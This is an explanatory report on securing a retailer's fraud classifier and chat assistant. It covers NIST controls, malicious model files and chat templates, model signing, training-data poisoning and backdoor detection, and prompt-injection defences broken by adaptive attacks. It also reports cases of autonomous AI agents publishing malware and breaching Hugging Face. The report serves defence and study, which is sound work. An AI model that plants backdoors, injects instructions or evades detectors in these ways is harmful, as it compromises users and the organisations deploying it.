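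Least privilege (AC-06 in the catalogue) means giving each person and program only the permissions they need. NIST applies it to models and pipelines, and suggests separate accounts for the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the software that monitors it. Each account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computers. At the retailer, the job that retrains the fraud classifier could read refund records and write a new model file, but a different account would deploy that file. The assistant's account could look up products and request refunds but not change the refund records. Permissions should also change over time. Once the retailer has fine-tuned the assistant, the fine-tuning job no longer needs access to the old tickets.

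This control transfers well because ordinary software enforces it. If the assistant has no permission to change prices, the database will reject the attempt, no matter how persuasive the message that prompted it. Megas and colleagues still think that AI systems may need new access policies, since they can interact in complex and unpredictable ways. A member of staff with broad permissions will normally use only some of them, but an assistant under an attacker's influence may try them all.

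A configuration baseline (CM-02) is a record of a system's approved state. Staff can compare the running system with it to find unauthorised changes. For predictive AI, NIST would extend the record to machine-learning libraries, the model's architecture, and the settings of the model, its data and its pipeline. The retailer should also record the assistant's system prompt, temperature and list of tools, because changing any of these can change its behaviour as much as a new version of the code. Staff can only use the baseline to find changes made since approval, so it won't help them find a backdoor that was already in the model when the retailer approved it.

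Vulnerability scanning (RA-05) relies on published lists of known flaws. NIST proposes scanning an AI system when it goes into service, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. It also notes that specialised machine-learning libraries are updated often. For the retailer, this could mean a scan after every monthly retraining. The scanner will find an outdated library, and some scanners can detect program code in a model file, but no published list covers the retailer's own fraud classifier. NIST also doesn't say which changes are significant, and with a language model, adding one sentence to the system prompt may be a significant change.

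The catalogue's impact analysis control (CM-04) requires staff to assess what a change to a system will do before they make it. A programmer can often do this by reading the code and tracing which parts use the altered function. But NIST warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and Megas and colleagues add that the effect may be impossible to foresee without making the change and testing the result. Impact analysis therefore means testing the change, preferably on a separate copy of the system.

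The retailer also has to choose what to measure. Suppose it tests two versions of the fraud classifier on 10,000 past refunds, of which 100 were fraudulent. The old version misses 20 of the frauds and wrongly holds 100 honest refunds. The new one misses 40 and wrongly holds 80. Both make 120 errors, so both are 98.8% accurate, and someone who checked only accuracy would not notice that the new version misses twice as many frauds.

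The catalogue's control against exfiltration (SC-07(10)) is meant to stop data from leaving the organisation without permission. Ordinary tools look for large transfers or connections to unfamiliar addresses, for instance. A model can also leak data a few words at a time in its normal answers, without causing unusual network traffic. NIST therefore calls for protection against losing training data, or the model itself, through everyday use of the application. It recommends simulated attacks, with their frequency based on how sensitive the data is. Extraction works better when the attacker already has part of the information, so a tester could give the assistant a customer's name and the start of a complaint from the old tickets and see whether it supplies the address.

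Monitoring (SI-04(02)) is the hardest of these controls to carry over. NIST asks for automated tools that identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, and that detect activity outside the "established parameters" for the model's responses. Somebody has to establish those parameters first. The retailer knows that nobody should log in to its database from an unknown computer at three in the morning, but it has no similar rule for fraud scores. Three small refund claims on one order may be a split claim or an honest return in three parcels. The outline doesn't specify a detection method or a minimum share of attacks that a tool should catch, so an auditor could confirm that the retailer has bought a monitoring tool without finding out whether it works.

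### Three groups of controls

The controls in these examples fall into three groups, based on how much the retailer has to know about a model's behaviour to tell whether a control is working. Some carry over unchanged. Others keep their usual mechanism but need new settings to cover models, training data and pipelines. The rest depend on knowing how the model behaves. NIST doesn't sort controls this way, but most of the table's material comes from its notes on outcomes and controls.

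| Group | Control | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Authentication | Staff and customers log in as before |
| Unchanged | Physical security | Locks and cameras protect the servers that run the models |
| Unchanged | Encryption | Staff encrypt tickets, refund records and model files |
| Unchanged | Software updates | Staff patch the website, the database and the machine-learning libraries |
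| Unchanged | Incident notices | The retailer informs customers and regulators as the law requires |
| New settings | Least privilege (AC-06) | The assistant, the retraining job and the monitoring software get separate, narrow accounts |
| New settings | Configuration baseline (CM-02) | The record includes the model version, the training data, the system prompt and the temperature |
| New settings | Vulnerability scanning (RA-05) | A scan follows each retraining and covers new model files |
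| New settings | Backups | Staff keep earlier models with the data and settings that produced them |
| New settings | Logging | The log holds the text that the assistant read before each refund |
| Depends on behaviour | Impact analysis (CM-04) | Staff test each change on past refunds and sample conversations |
| Depends on behaviour | Preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)) | Testers try to draw personal details out of the assistant |
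| Depends on behaviour | Monitoring (SI-04(02)) | Staff decide which scores and conversations are odd enough to investigate |
| Depends on behaviour | Quality thresholds (SA-15(01)) | Staff refuse to release a classifier that misses too many known frauds |
| Depends on behaviour | Input validation (SI-10) | Staff look for harmful instructions in customers' messages |

A control that carries over unchanged can still leave a gap. Encryption stops a thief from reading a stolen copy of the ticket database, but an assistant that learned an address from those tickets can still repeat it to a stranger. Megas and colleagues write that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access in use. If the retailer classifies its tickets as confidential, it should classify the fine-tuned model as confidential too, and reconsider letting the public talk to it.

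Backups carry over only in part. If an update damages the website, the retailer can restore last week's working version. It can do the same if poisoned refund records spoiled this month's classifier, provided that it kept a model and a dataset from before the poisoning. But Megas and colleagues point out that earlier models may share a newly discovered weakness, such as susceptibility to adversarial inputs. If last month's classifier also let split claims through, restoring it won't stop fraudsters who split their claims.

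Input validation belongs in different groups for the two models. The fraud classifier takes figures, so ordinary code can reject a negative amount or a date in the future. The assistant takes free text, and nobody can list all the safe messages. The further controls that NIST is considering for the overlay include "Predictable Behavior", which requires an organisation to verify that a system responds to invalid input in a predictable, documented way. The retailer could do that for its refund form in an afternoon, but for the assistant it has no definition of invalid input and no document describing the right response. Filters for suspicious wording exist, but attackers can rephrase their messages to avoid them.

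### What the retailer gains from the table

Of the eight threats that require knowledge of the models, the retailer can handle four fairly well by using ordinary controls with new settings, without having to predict what a model will do. Logging the text that the assistant read lets the retailer find out who prompted a refund. A cap on tool calls per message ends long loops. A limit on claims per account slows down copying of the fraud classifier. Removing names and addresses from the tickets before fine-tuning prevents the model from learning them there. This last measure is ordinary data minimisation, which privacy officers have long recommended for test databases.

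The other four are the supplier's planted instruction, the backdoor in the downloaded model, the fraudulent claims that staff approve and the classifier then learns from, and the refund that a customer talks the assistant into. Narrow permissions limit the damage from some of these, but they don't stop a model from giving a wrong answer within its permissions. The assistant must be able to issue some refunds to be useful, and a customer can try to get one of those dishonestly.

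The retailer can still shrink this remainder by taking decisions away from the model. Megas and colleagues compare ordinary database queries, where programmers can tightly control which records come back, with search by meaning, which often supplies text to a language model. Search by meaning returns whatever seems relevant, and its limits are harder to enforce. If the retailer puts customers' orders into the assistant's document store, it must rely on the search and the model to keep one customer's orders from being shown to another. If ordinary code instead fetches only the logged-in customer's orders, the assistant never receives anyone else's. Similarly, the refund tool can check the return date and price itself rather than rely on the values the assistant supplies.

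Each decision moved into ordinary code needs a rule, but the retailer presumably bought an assistant partly to handle cases that its rules did not foresee. A customer whose parcel arrived a day late because of a strike may deserve an exception to the return deadline, but the code will refuse it and a person will have to step in. This is probably still worthwhile for refunds, since money is at stake and the rules are short. It makes less sense for questions about which kettle to buy, where writing a rule for every answer would make the model unnecessary.

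### Software that people can prove secure

Ordinary code has a further advantage over models, because people can sometimes prove that it is secure. Formal verification uses a computer-checkable mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. This has long taken too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. AI models that can write proofs should reduce that work.

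A proof that a program behaves properly covers every input within the proof's stated limits, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Proofs could eventually replace some of the scanning and patching in the ordinary part of the retailer's system, at least for the kinds of flaw they rule out.

Such a proof needs a specification, which a large language model lacks. "No memory errors" is easy to state precisely, but nobody can define bad advice, or obedience to a supplier's hidden instruction, exactly enough for a proof checker. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem. The code that runs the model can be free of memory errors while the model recommends a fake login page.

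Predictive models are a partial exception, because some of their useful properties are easy to write down. The retailer might require that raising the amount of a refund, with everything else equal, never lowers its fraud score. Developers can guarantee this for some kinds of model. But the rule would not stop a fraudster from splitting a large claim into small ones, because it allows each small claim to get a low score. NIST includes "Formal Correspondence" among the controls it may add to the predictive overlay. In the catalogue, this control requires a developer to write a formal specification of the security-relevant parts of a system and to show, by proof as far as feasible, that the specification agrees with the security policy. The outline gives only the control's title, so it is unclear whether NIST would apply it to the model itself or only to the software around the model.

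The software around the model is the more promising target for proof. The rule that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid is a complete specification, and it doesn't involve language or intentions. If the retailer proved that its refund tool follows this rule for every request it can receive, the guarantee would hold no matter what the assistant requested or who had persuaded it to make the request.

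## Does a secure training pipeline guarantee a sound model?

The retailer's threat model lists two dangers in the language model it downloaded: code that runs on loading, and a backdoor in the parameters (also called weights). Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code as a well-understood risk, for which ordinary software security and malware scanning are the first defence. A secure pipeline can keep out most such code, but it cannot guarantee a sound model, because a hidden behaviour can enter through training data that the developer collected in the normal way.

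### Files that run code when loaded

Python programmers often save models and other objects with pickle, a format that comes with the language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and a program that loads the file carries them out. Some instructions fetch a function from the software on the computer, and others call it. Ordinary models need these instructions to reassemble their parts, but an attacker can use them to fetch the function that runs system commands and call it with a command of their own. The attack can therefore succeed as the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

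*DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A company that refuses all pickle files must therefore either do without some reputable models or convert them first on an isolated computer.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the company created another format, safetensors, so that shared weights couldn't execute code. A safetensors file contains a short description of the model's tables of numbers, followed by the numbers, so the loader has no instructions to carry out. The loading software could still have had bugs. Hugging Face and two partners commissioned an outside audit, and according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and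 ready to become the default*, the results allowed them to move towards making safetensors the default format.

Companies that need pickle files can use a restricted loader, which permits only approved functions, or a scanner, which inspects the file before anyone loads it. Both make many mistakes. Qin and colleagues report that one restricted loader refused 51 of 252 harmless models, and that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706. Staff who see that many false alarms will probably start ignoring them.

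Scanners also miss attacks. Many rely on lists of safe and dangerous functions, which *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes as inherently incomplete. A scanner may also unpack a file differently from the program that loads it, and miss a part that the program runs. The file may also alter a lookup table during loading, so that a harmless-looking reference leads to a dangerous function. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites a February 2025 report of malicious models on Hugging Face that escaped detection because their pickle files were broken. A broken file can still do harm because the loader may run the attacker's instructions before it reaches the fault.

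Qin and colleagues built a scanner that tracks what each instruction would do without carrying out the dangerous ones. It caught all 92 malicious models in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The malicious models used attacks that earlier researchers had described or that the team had found itself, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the scanner would catch attacks nobody has thought of yet.

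### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Safer formats have not ended the problem, because a model comes with other files and settings. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, though fewer people may have been affected, since one person can download a model several times. All five used GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Like safetensors, GGUF stores data rather than instructions.

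In the larger campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model file, in a section that loaders never read. Days later, the attacker changed the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The new template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would unpack and start the hidden program. If a user's message contained a trigger phrase, another attacker's template inserted a false instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

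The safetensors loader would have rejected the file with the hidden program, because it requires the model's data to fill the file exactly. But safetensors models have chat templates too, usually in a separate file, and the format doesn't make those trustworthy. The retailer can at least read a template, unlike billions of weights, and comparing the template with the original developer's version should take a few minutes.

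Attackers have also put ordinary Python files next to the model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that an AI agent had published on 24 November. Its configuration file pointed to a program for stealing passwords and keys, which ran if the user allowed the loader to trust code from the repository. The agent tested the program on its own machine and published its own secrets. It then uploaded a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

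The tools and the hub need protection as well. In June 2026, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw that let malicious models run an attacker's code. In July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its production infrastructure (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). An intruder who controlled a hub's storage could replace a good model with a bad one under the same name. The retailer therefore needs a way to check files without trusting the hub.

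### What a signature proves

A developer can provide such a check by signing the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how this works. Software computes a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, which the developer signs. After downloading the model, the retailer computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

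The retailer also has to know who signed the model. With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, a developer can log in through an existing account, and the service issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. Sigstore's *Security model* requires every certificate to appear in a public log, so people can spot one issued in their name without their knowledge. A thief who takes over the account can still sign a file, but the certificate will appear in the log. The retailer must decide in advance which account it expects. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a malicious model with their own account and the check would pass.

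A provenance record describes how a model was made, including its training data, code and base model. A bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. The retailer's list would include the base model, the ticket dataset and the machine-learning libraries. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the retailer can check whether it used that dataset. Signing these documents proves who made the claims in them and that nobody has changed them since, but a developer can still forget a dataset or lie about it.

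Model signatures don't yet cover much of this history. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, still lists training-data sources and the hardware used among the details it wants to add to its signing format.

Red Hat lists model and dataset poisoning among the attacks that signing helps prevent. Signing helps when someone adds the poison after the developer has signed. But a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign a poisoned model, and every signature check will pass. The signature proves who produced the files and that they are unaltered, but it does not show how the model behaves.

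### How much poison does an attacker need?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens (fragments of text).

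The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers then measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of a model's writing. An increase of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged.

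The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A 0.1% share would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The trigger made the models write gibberish, and without it they wrote normally. It did not make them leak data, obey an attacker or help with anything harmful. In the retailer's assistant, such a backdoor would be a nuisance to anyone who typed the phrase. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it in a model that had only learned to predict text. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive later training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. The results also do not show that 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour, or for models much larger than 13 billion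 parameters.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

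The fine-tuning result is the more worrying for the retailer, which trains its assistant on old tickets. But the researchers wrote both the request and the harmful answer in each poisoned example, whereas a customer writes only the request in a ticket and staff write the answer. To plant a similar backdoor, a fraudster would have to get staff to give the desired answer many times, or have an accomplice on the staff.

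Outsiders have more control over training data when developers collect text or images from the web. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for about $60. Such a dataset is a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what later users download. If the list's compilers recorded a hash of each image, users could detect the change. This ordinary integrity check protects the training data, provided that the original images were sound.

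### Poison that filters cannot see

Gibberish and odd trigger phrases are fairly easy to find if someone looks for them, but poisoned training data can also look harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to be fond of a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions briefly. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it, leaving answers such as "59°" or "A software intermediary". Other models fine-tuned on these answers picked up the preference.

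The team gave a language model a full description of the attack and its target and asked it to filter out the poisoned examples, but it flagged at most 5.8% of them. After training on the remaining data, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers to questions about its favourite things, about as often as without the filter. When another model reworded every answer, the figure was still 44%. The filters were reasonable, since they removed all the poisoned examples in a more conventional attack that used a strange word as its trigger.

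In this attack, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The apparent contradiction with Souly and colleagues may come from a difference between the attacks. Clean text hardly ever contains a rare trigger phrase, so training on it does little to weaken the model's response to that phrase. A general preference affects ordinary answers, so clean examples can dilute it. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

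Most of the poisoned datasets contained only poisoned examples, and even in the version with a trigger, 25,000 of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. Unlike a few dishonest customers, a company that sold the retailer a ready-made set of sample conversations could supply that much of its data.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

If filters can miss the poison, the retailer could look for the backdoor after training. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded work on this for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters and works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It did better as models grew but takes a lot of computing power.

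Four detectors in the programme perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried them on twelve models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier test on question-answering models, most detectors lost little accuracy. The weakness still matters because an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to work every time.

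Detectors also raise false alarms over "natural" backdoors, which nobody planted. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because some of it may remain after the repair.

Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It prompts a model to repeat pieces of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether they affect the model as a trigger tends to, for instance by drawing its attention away from the rest of the prompt and making its output unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose trigger produced a fixed response,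 and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in twenty would still have about an even chance of flagging none of them.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs access to the weights and works less well on triggers that produce varied responses. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak signs of memorisation.

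Their own method compares the suspect model with one the defender trusts. They train the trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, which teaches it the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In tests on eight backdoored models, prompts related to the backdoor ranked well above chance, but the researchers had deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers in the test prompts. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to hope that a general collection of prompts covers something similar.

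A detector also has to withstand attackers who know how it works. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the model, and it succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker knew which part of the model the method examined and disguised that part, the method succeeded on 0 of 16. The disguised backdoors could still work every time.

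Another option is to screen prompts while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) presents a filter for models fine-tuned through small add-ons called adapters. In benchmark tests, the filter rejected 98.49% of prompts containing a trigger and let 96.59% of clean prompts through. At that rate, a retailer that receives 10,000 clean messages a day would reject about 340 of them.

A team can try out a detector on Gaperon-8B, an openly available model with a harmless backdoor. During early training, its developers planted a Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that after the trigger appeared, simple tests of the model's internal activity still indicated English through most of its later layers. A monitor that looked for French inside the model could therefore miss the switch until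 shortly before the output.

### Defending without a reliable detector

The retailer can still make poisoning harder by limiting how many training tickets come from one customer and searching for rare phrases that recur across supposedly unrelated tickets. Draganov and colleagues' results suggest also limiting the share of examples from any outside supplier. That limit would not be enough against a trigger phrase, since 250 documents are a tiny part of a large dataset. The retailer also can't vet the data behind the base model, so it has to choose a developer it has reason to trust and check that developer's signature.

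Comparing versions can reveal changes that nobody announced. If the retailer's configuration baseline includes file hashes, the retailer can detect a new chat template in a later download. It can also give the old and new models the same prompts and have staff read the answers that differ. For the fraud classifier, the usual test on past refunds can expose poisoning, provided that staff have checked those refunds by hand and kept them out of training. If a version suddenly gives low scores to known frauds, staff can retrain the classifier without the most recent records and see whether the problem disappears. None of these checks will reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test set, or one that both versions share.

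The narrow permissions already recommended for the assistant are the most dependable measure here too, because they work even if nobody finds the backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) examines a backdoored agent that sends out stored user data through its tools. The retailer's assistant would have trouble doing this if its server could connect only to the product search and the refund tool.

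The retailer can set these limits by assuming that the assistant will do whatever an attacker wants. Suppose the refund tool allows automatic refunds of up to €100 per account each month and sends anything above that to staff. An attacker who knows the trigger and controls 30 accounts could take at most €3,000 a month. If that is too much, the retailer can lower the limit without finding the trigger or even knowing whether one exists.

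## Why can a model's weaknesses not be patched like software bugs?

Spending caps and narrow permissions limit the retailer's losses from an attack, but they leave the weakness in the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's NCSC in December 2025, David C argues that language models lack the boundary that lets programmers reliably prevent SQL injection. The article warns against comparing the two attacks, which look so alike that many web developers expect the same remedy to work for both.

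### What a parameterised query does

Suppose customers can look up an order on the retailer's website by typing a surname. A carelessly written program pastes the surname into the text of a database command and sends the whole text to the database. If a visitor types part of a command instead of a surname, the database runs it, because nothing separates the visitor's text from the programmer's. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a gap where the surname belongs and sending the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives for the gap as a value to look up, so if a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that surname and finds none. The programmer doesn't need to recognise attacks or know which ones exist.

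A language model has no such gap, because it predicts each token from the whole of its input, whoever wrote it. The retailer can put labels around the customer's message, and the developer can train the model to give the system prompt priority. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the message, but they can't rule it out. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The model has no built-in way to treat that instruction differently from the recruiter's.

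In security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The retailer's assistant can become one because customers cannot use the refund tool directly but can talk to a model that can use it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because nobody knows how to make the model itself perform such checks reliably. He advises reducing the likelihood of attacks and the damage they do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

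The argument concerns current models, and David C says only that a complete remedy may never exist. Researchers have tried to build something like a parameterised query for models. One attempt, StruQ, gives the model instructions and data in separate portions and trains it to follow only the instructions in the instruction portion. Unlike a database, which enforces that separation, the model has to learn it.

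In its outline for predictive AI, NIST recommends parsing incoming data for system-level commands, much as security tools identify SQL injection (SI-03(08), the control for detecting unauthorised commands). This appears to contradict the advice above, but there is little conflict because system commands have a fixed grammar that a parser can recognise, and the outline covers predictive models, which don't take instructions in English. NIST also compares its check with the detection of SQL injection, not with the parameterised queries that prevent it. It adds that even a command that cannot run is worth detecting, because the attacker may be using the response to refine an attack.

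The advice would fail for a language model, but somebody could easily apply it to one because NIST's job-screening example is very close to David C's. A parser could find a system command hidden in a CV, but it could not pick out a sentence asking for the candidate to get an interview, because that sentence is ordinary English and honest applicants write the same thing.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

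Since nobody can separate instructions from data inside the model, developers have tried to make attacks fail more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of these defences. The defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually against fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose methods not adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks instead.

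The researchers' attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, sees how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising attempts and changes them. In the search method, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time. In the reinforcement-learning method, the attacking model also learned from its results, over 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. The researchers used gradients against only one defence, because they consider gradient-based attacks unreliable on text. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 combinations of defence, model and task.

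For each defence, the table gives the highest success rate for an automated attack in the paper's main text. This rate is the share of test cases in which the attack reached its goal, usually after many attempts.

| Kind of defence | Name | Attacker's goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added prompt text | Spotlighting | Unauthorised tool use | Over 95% |
| Added prompt text | Prompt Sandwiching | Unauthorised tool use | Over 95% |
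| Added prompt text | RPO | Harmful answer | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Harmful answer | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | A phrase the attacker chose | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Unauthorised tool use | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | Unauthorised tool use | Over 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Unauthorised tool use | Over 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Unauthorised tool use | Over 90% |
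| Filter | PIGuard | Unauthorised tool use | 71% |
| Secret test | Data Sentinel | A different task from the user's | Every case tested |
| Secret test | MELON | Unauthorised tool use | 95% |

The tool-use tests come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, chat, travel and office work, according to *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026). AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded in as few as 1% of cases against the first two defences in the table, and in 2% against MetaSecAlign. The defences cannot be ranked from the table because the tests differ too much.

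The successful attacks exploited how each defence works. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The attackers presented the harmful action as a step the model had to complete before it could fulfil that request, and repeating the request didn't stop this. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. An attacker who knew this could write an instruction that applied only when the model wasn't summarising. The search still succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge.

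Filters are separate models that read the main model's input or output and block anything that looks like an attack. They are popular because a company can add one without changing the main model. But many of the attacks that got past them read like routine office procedure, such as a note that company policy requires deleting a temporary file. The retailer's filter would have the same difficulty with a product page stating that refunds for a certain kettle need no inspection, because the wording doesn't show whether that is the retailer's actual policy. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

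A stricter filter can also block much of the assistant's ordinary work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the PIGuard filter reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 82% to 20.5% on a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent doing everyday tasks. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 60% to 5%. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence because they are easy to install and stop some careless attackers.

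The researchers favoured the attacker by setting no tight limit on computing power and giving the search method access to the filters' confidence scores. A supplier who plants a sentence in a product page gets no such feedback. But most of the filters are public, as is the retailer's base model, so a determined supplier could set up a similar assistant and practise on it. People also remained better attackers than the software. On a selection of the challenges, the search method succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

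Image classifiers have a similar history. After papers described adversarial examples in 2013 and 2014, many researchers published defences at leading conferences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Adversarial training that generated new attacks throughout did help, but only against the kinds of attack it covered. Algorithms that need little computation fool image classifiers much better than people can, so researchers have a fairly strong automatic test. They have no equally strong test for language models, and a person may still break a defence that withstands an automated attack.

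### The figures for 2026 models

Recent models are nonetheless much harder to fool. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, and developers quote its results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with their models. In July 2026, attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The figure was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic describes another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

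Failure rates depend heavily on the test. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Luna had the lowest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Gray Swan's benchmark reversed the order, so a company using it to choose among the three would pick a different model. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

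An agent's vulnerability also depends on its environment. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface with safeguards on, the chance that at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

It is also unclear how well the best results would hold up against new attacks. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes the Gray Swan benchmark as 1,130 attacks used across 28 scenarios. If nobody adapted those attacks to Opus 5, the 2.0% measures resistance only to existing attacks, and an attacker who worked on that model for a month could probably succeed more often. Schneier on Security concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The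 retailer cannot apply any of these figures to its own model because it fine-tuned that model itself. It would have to test the model and would still need a design that survives a successful attack.

### Limits that hold when an attacker fools the model

Such a design puts the limits in ordinary code, outside the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent like this. Each follows, to some degree, the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

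The strictest design is the action selector. The model turns a customer's message into one of a few fixed actions, such as showing the last order, starting a return or calling a member of staff. It never sees the result, so a supplier's hidden sentence cannot influence its choice, but it also cannot compare two kettles for a customer.

In plan-then-execute, the model must write down the tool calls it will make before it reads documents. If the plan is to search the products and answer the customer, a sentence planted in a document cannot add a refund to the plan. It can still change the answer, for example by inserting a link to a fake login page. The retailer could use ordinary code to remove links to other websites.

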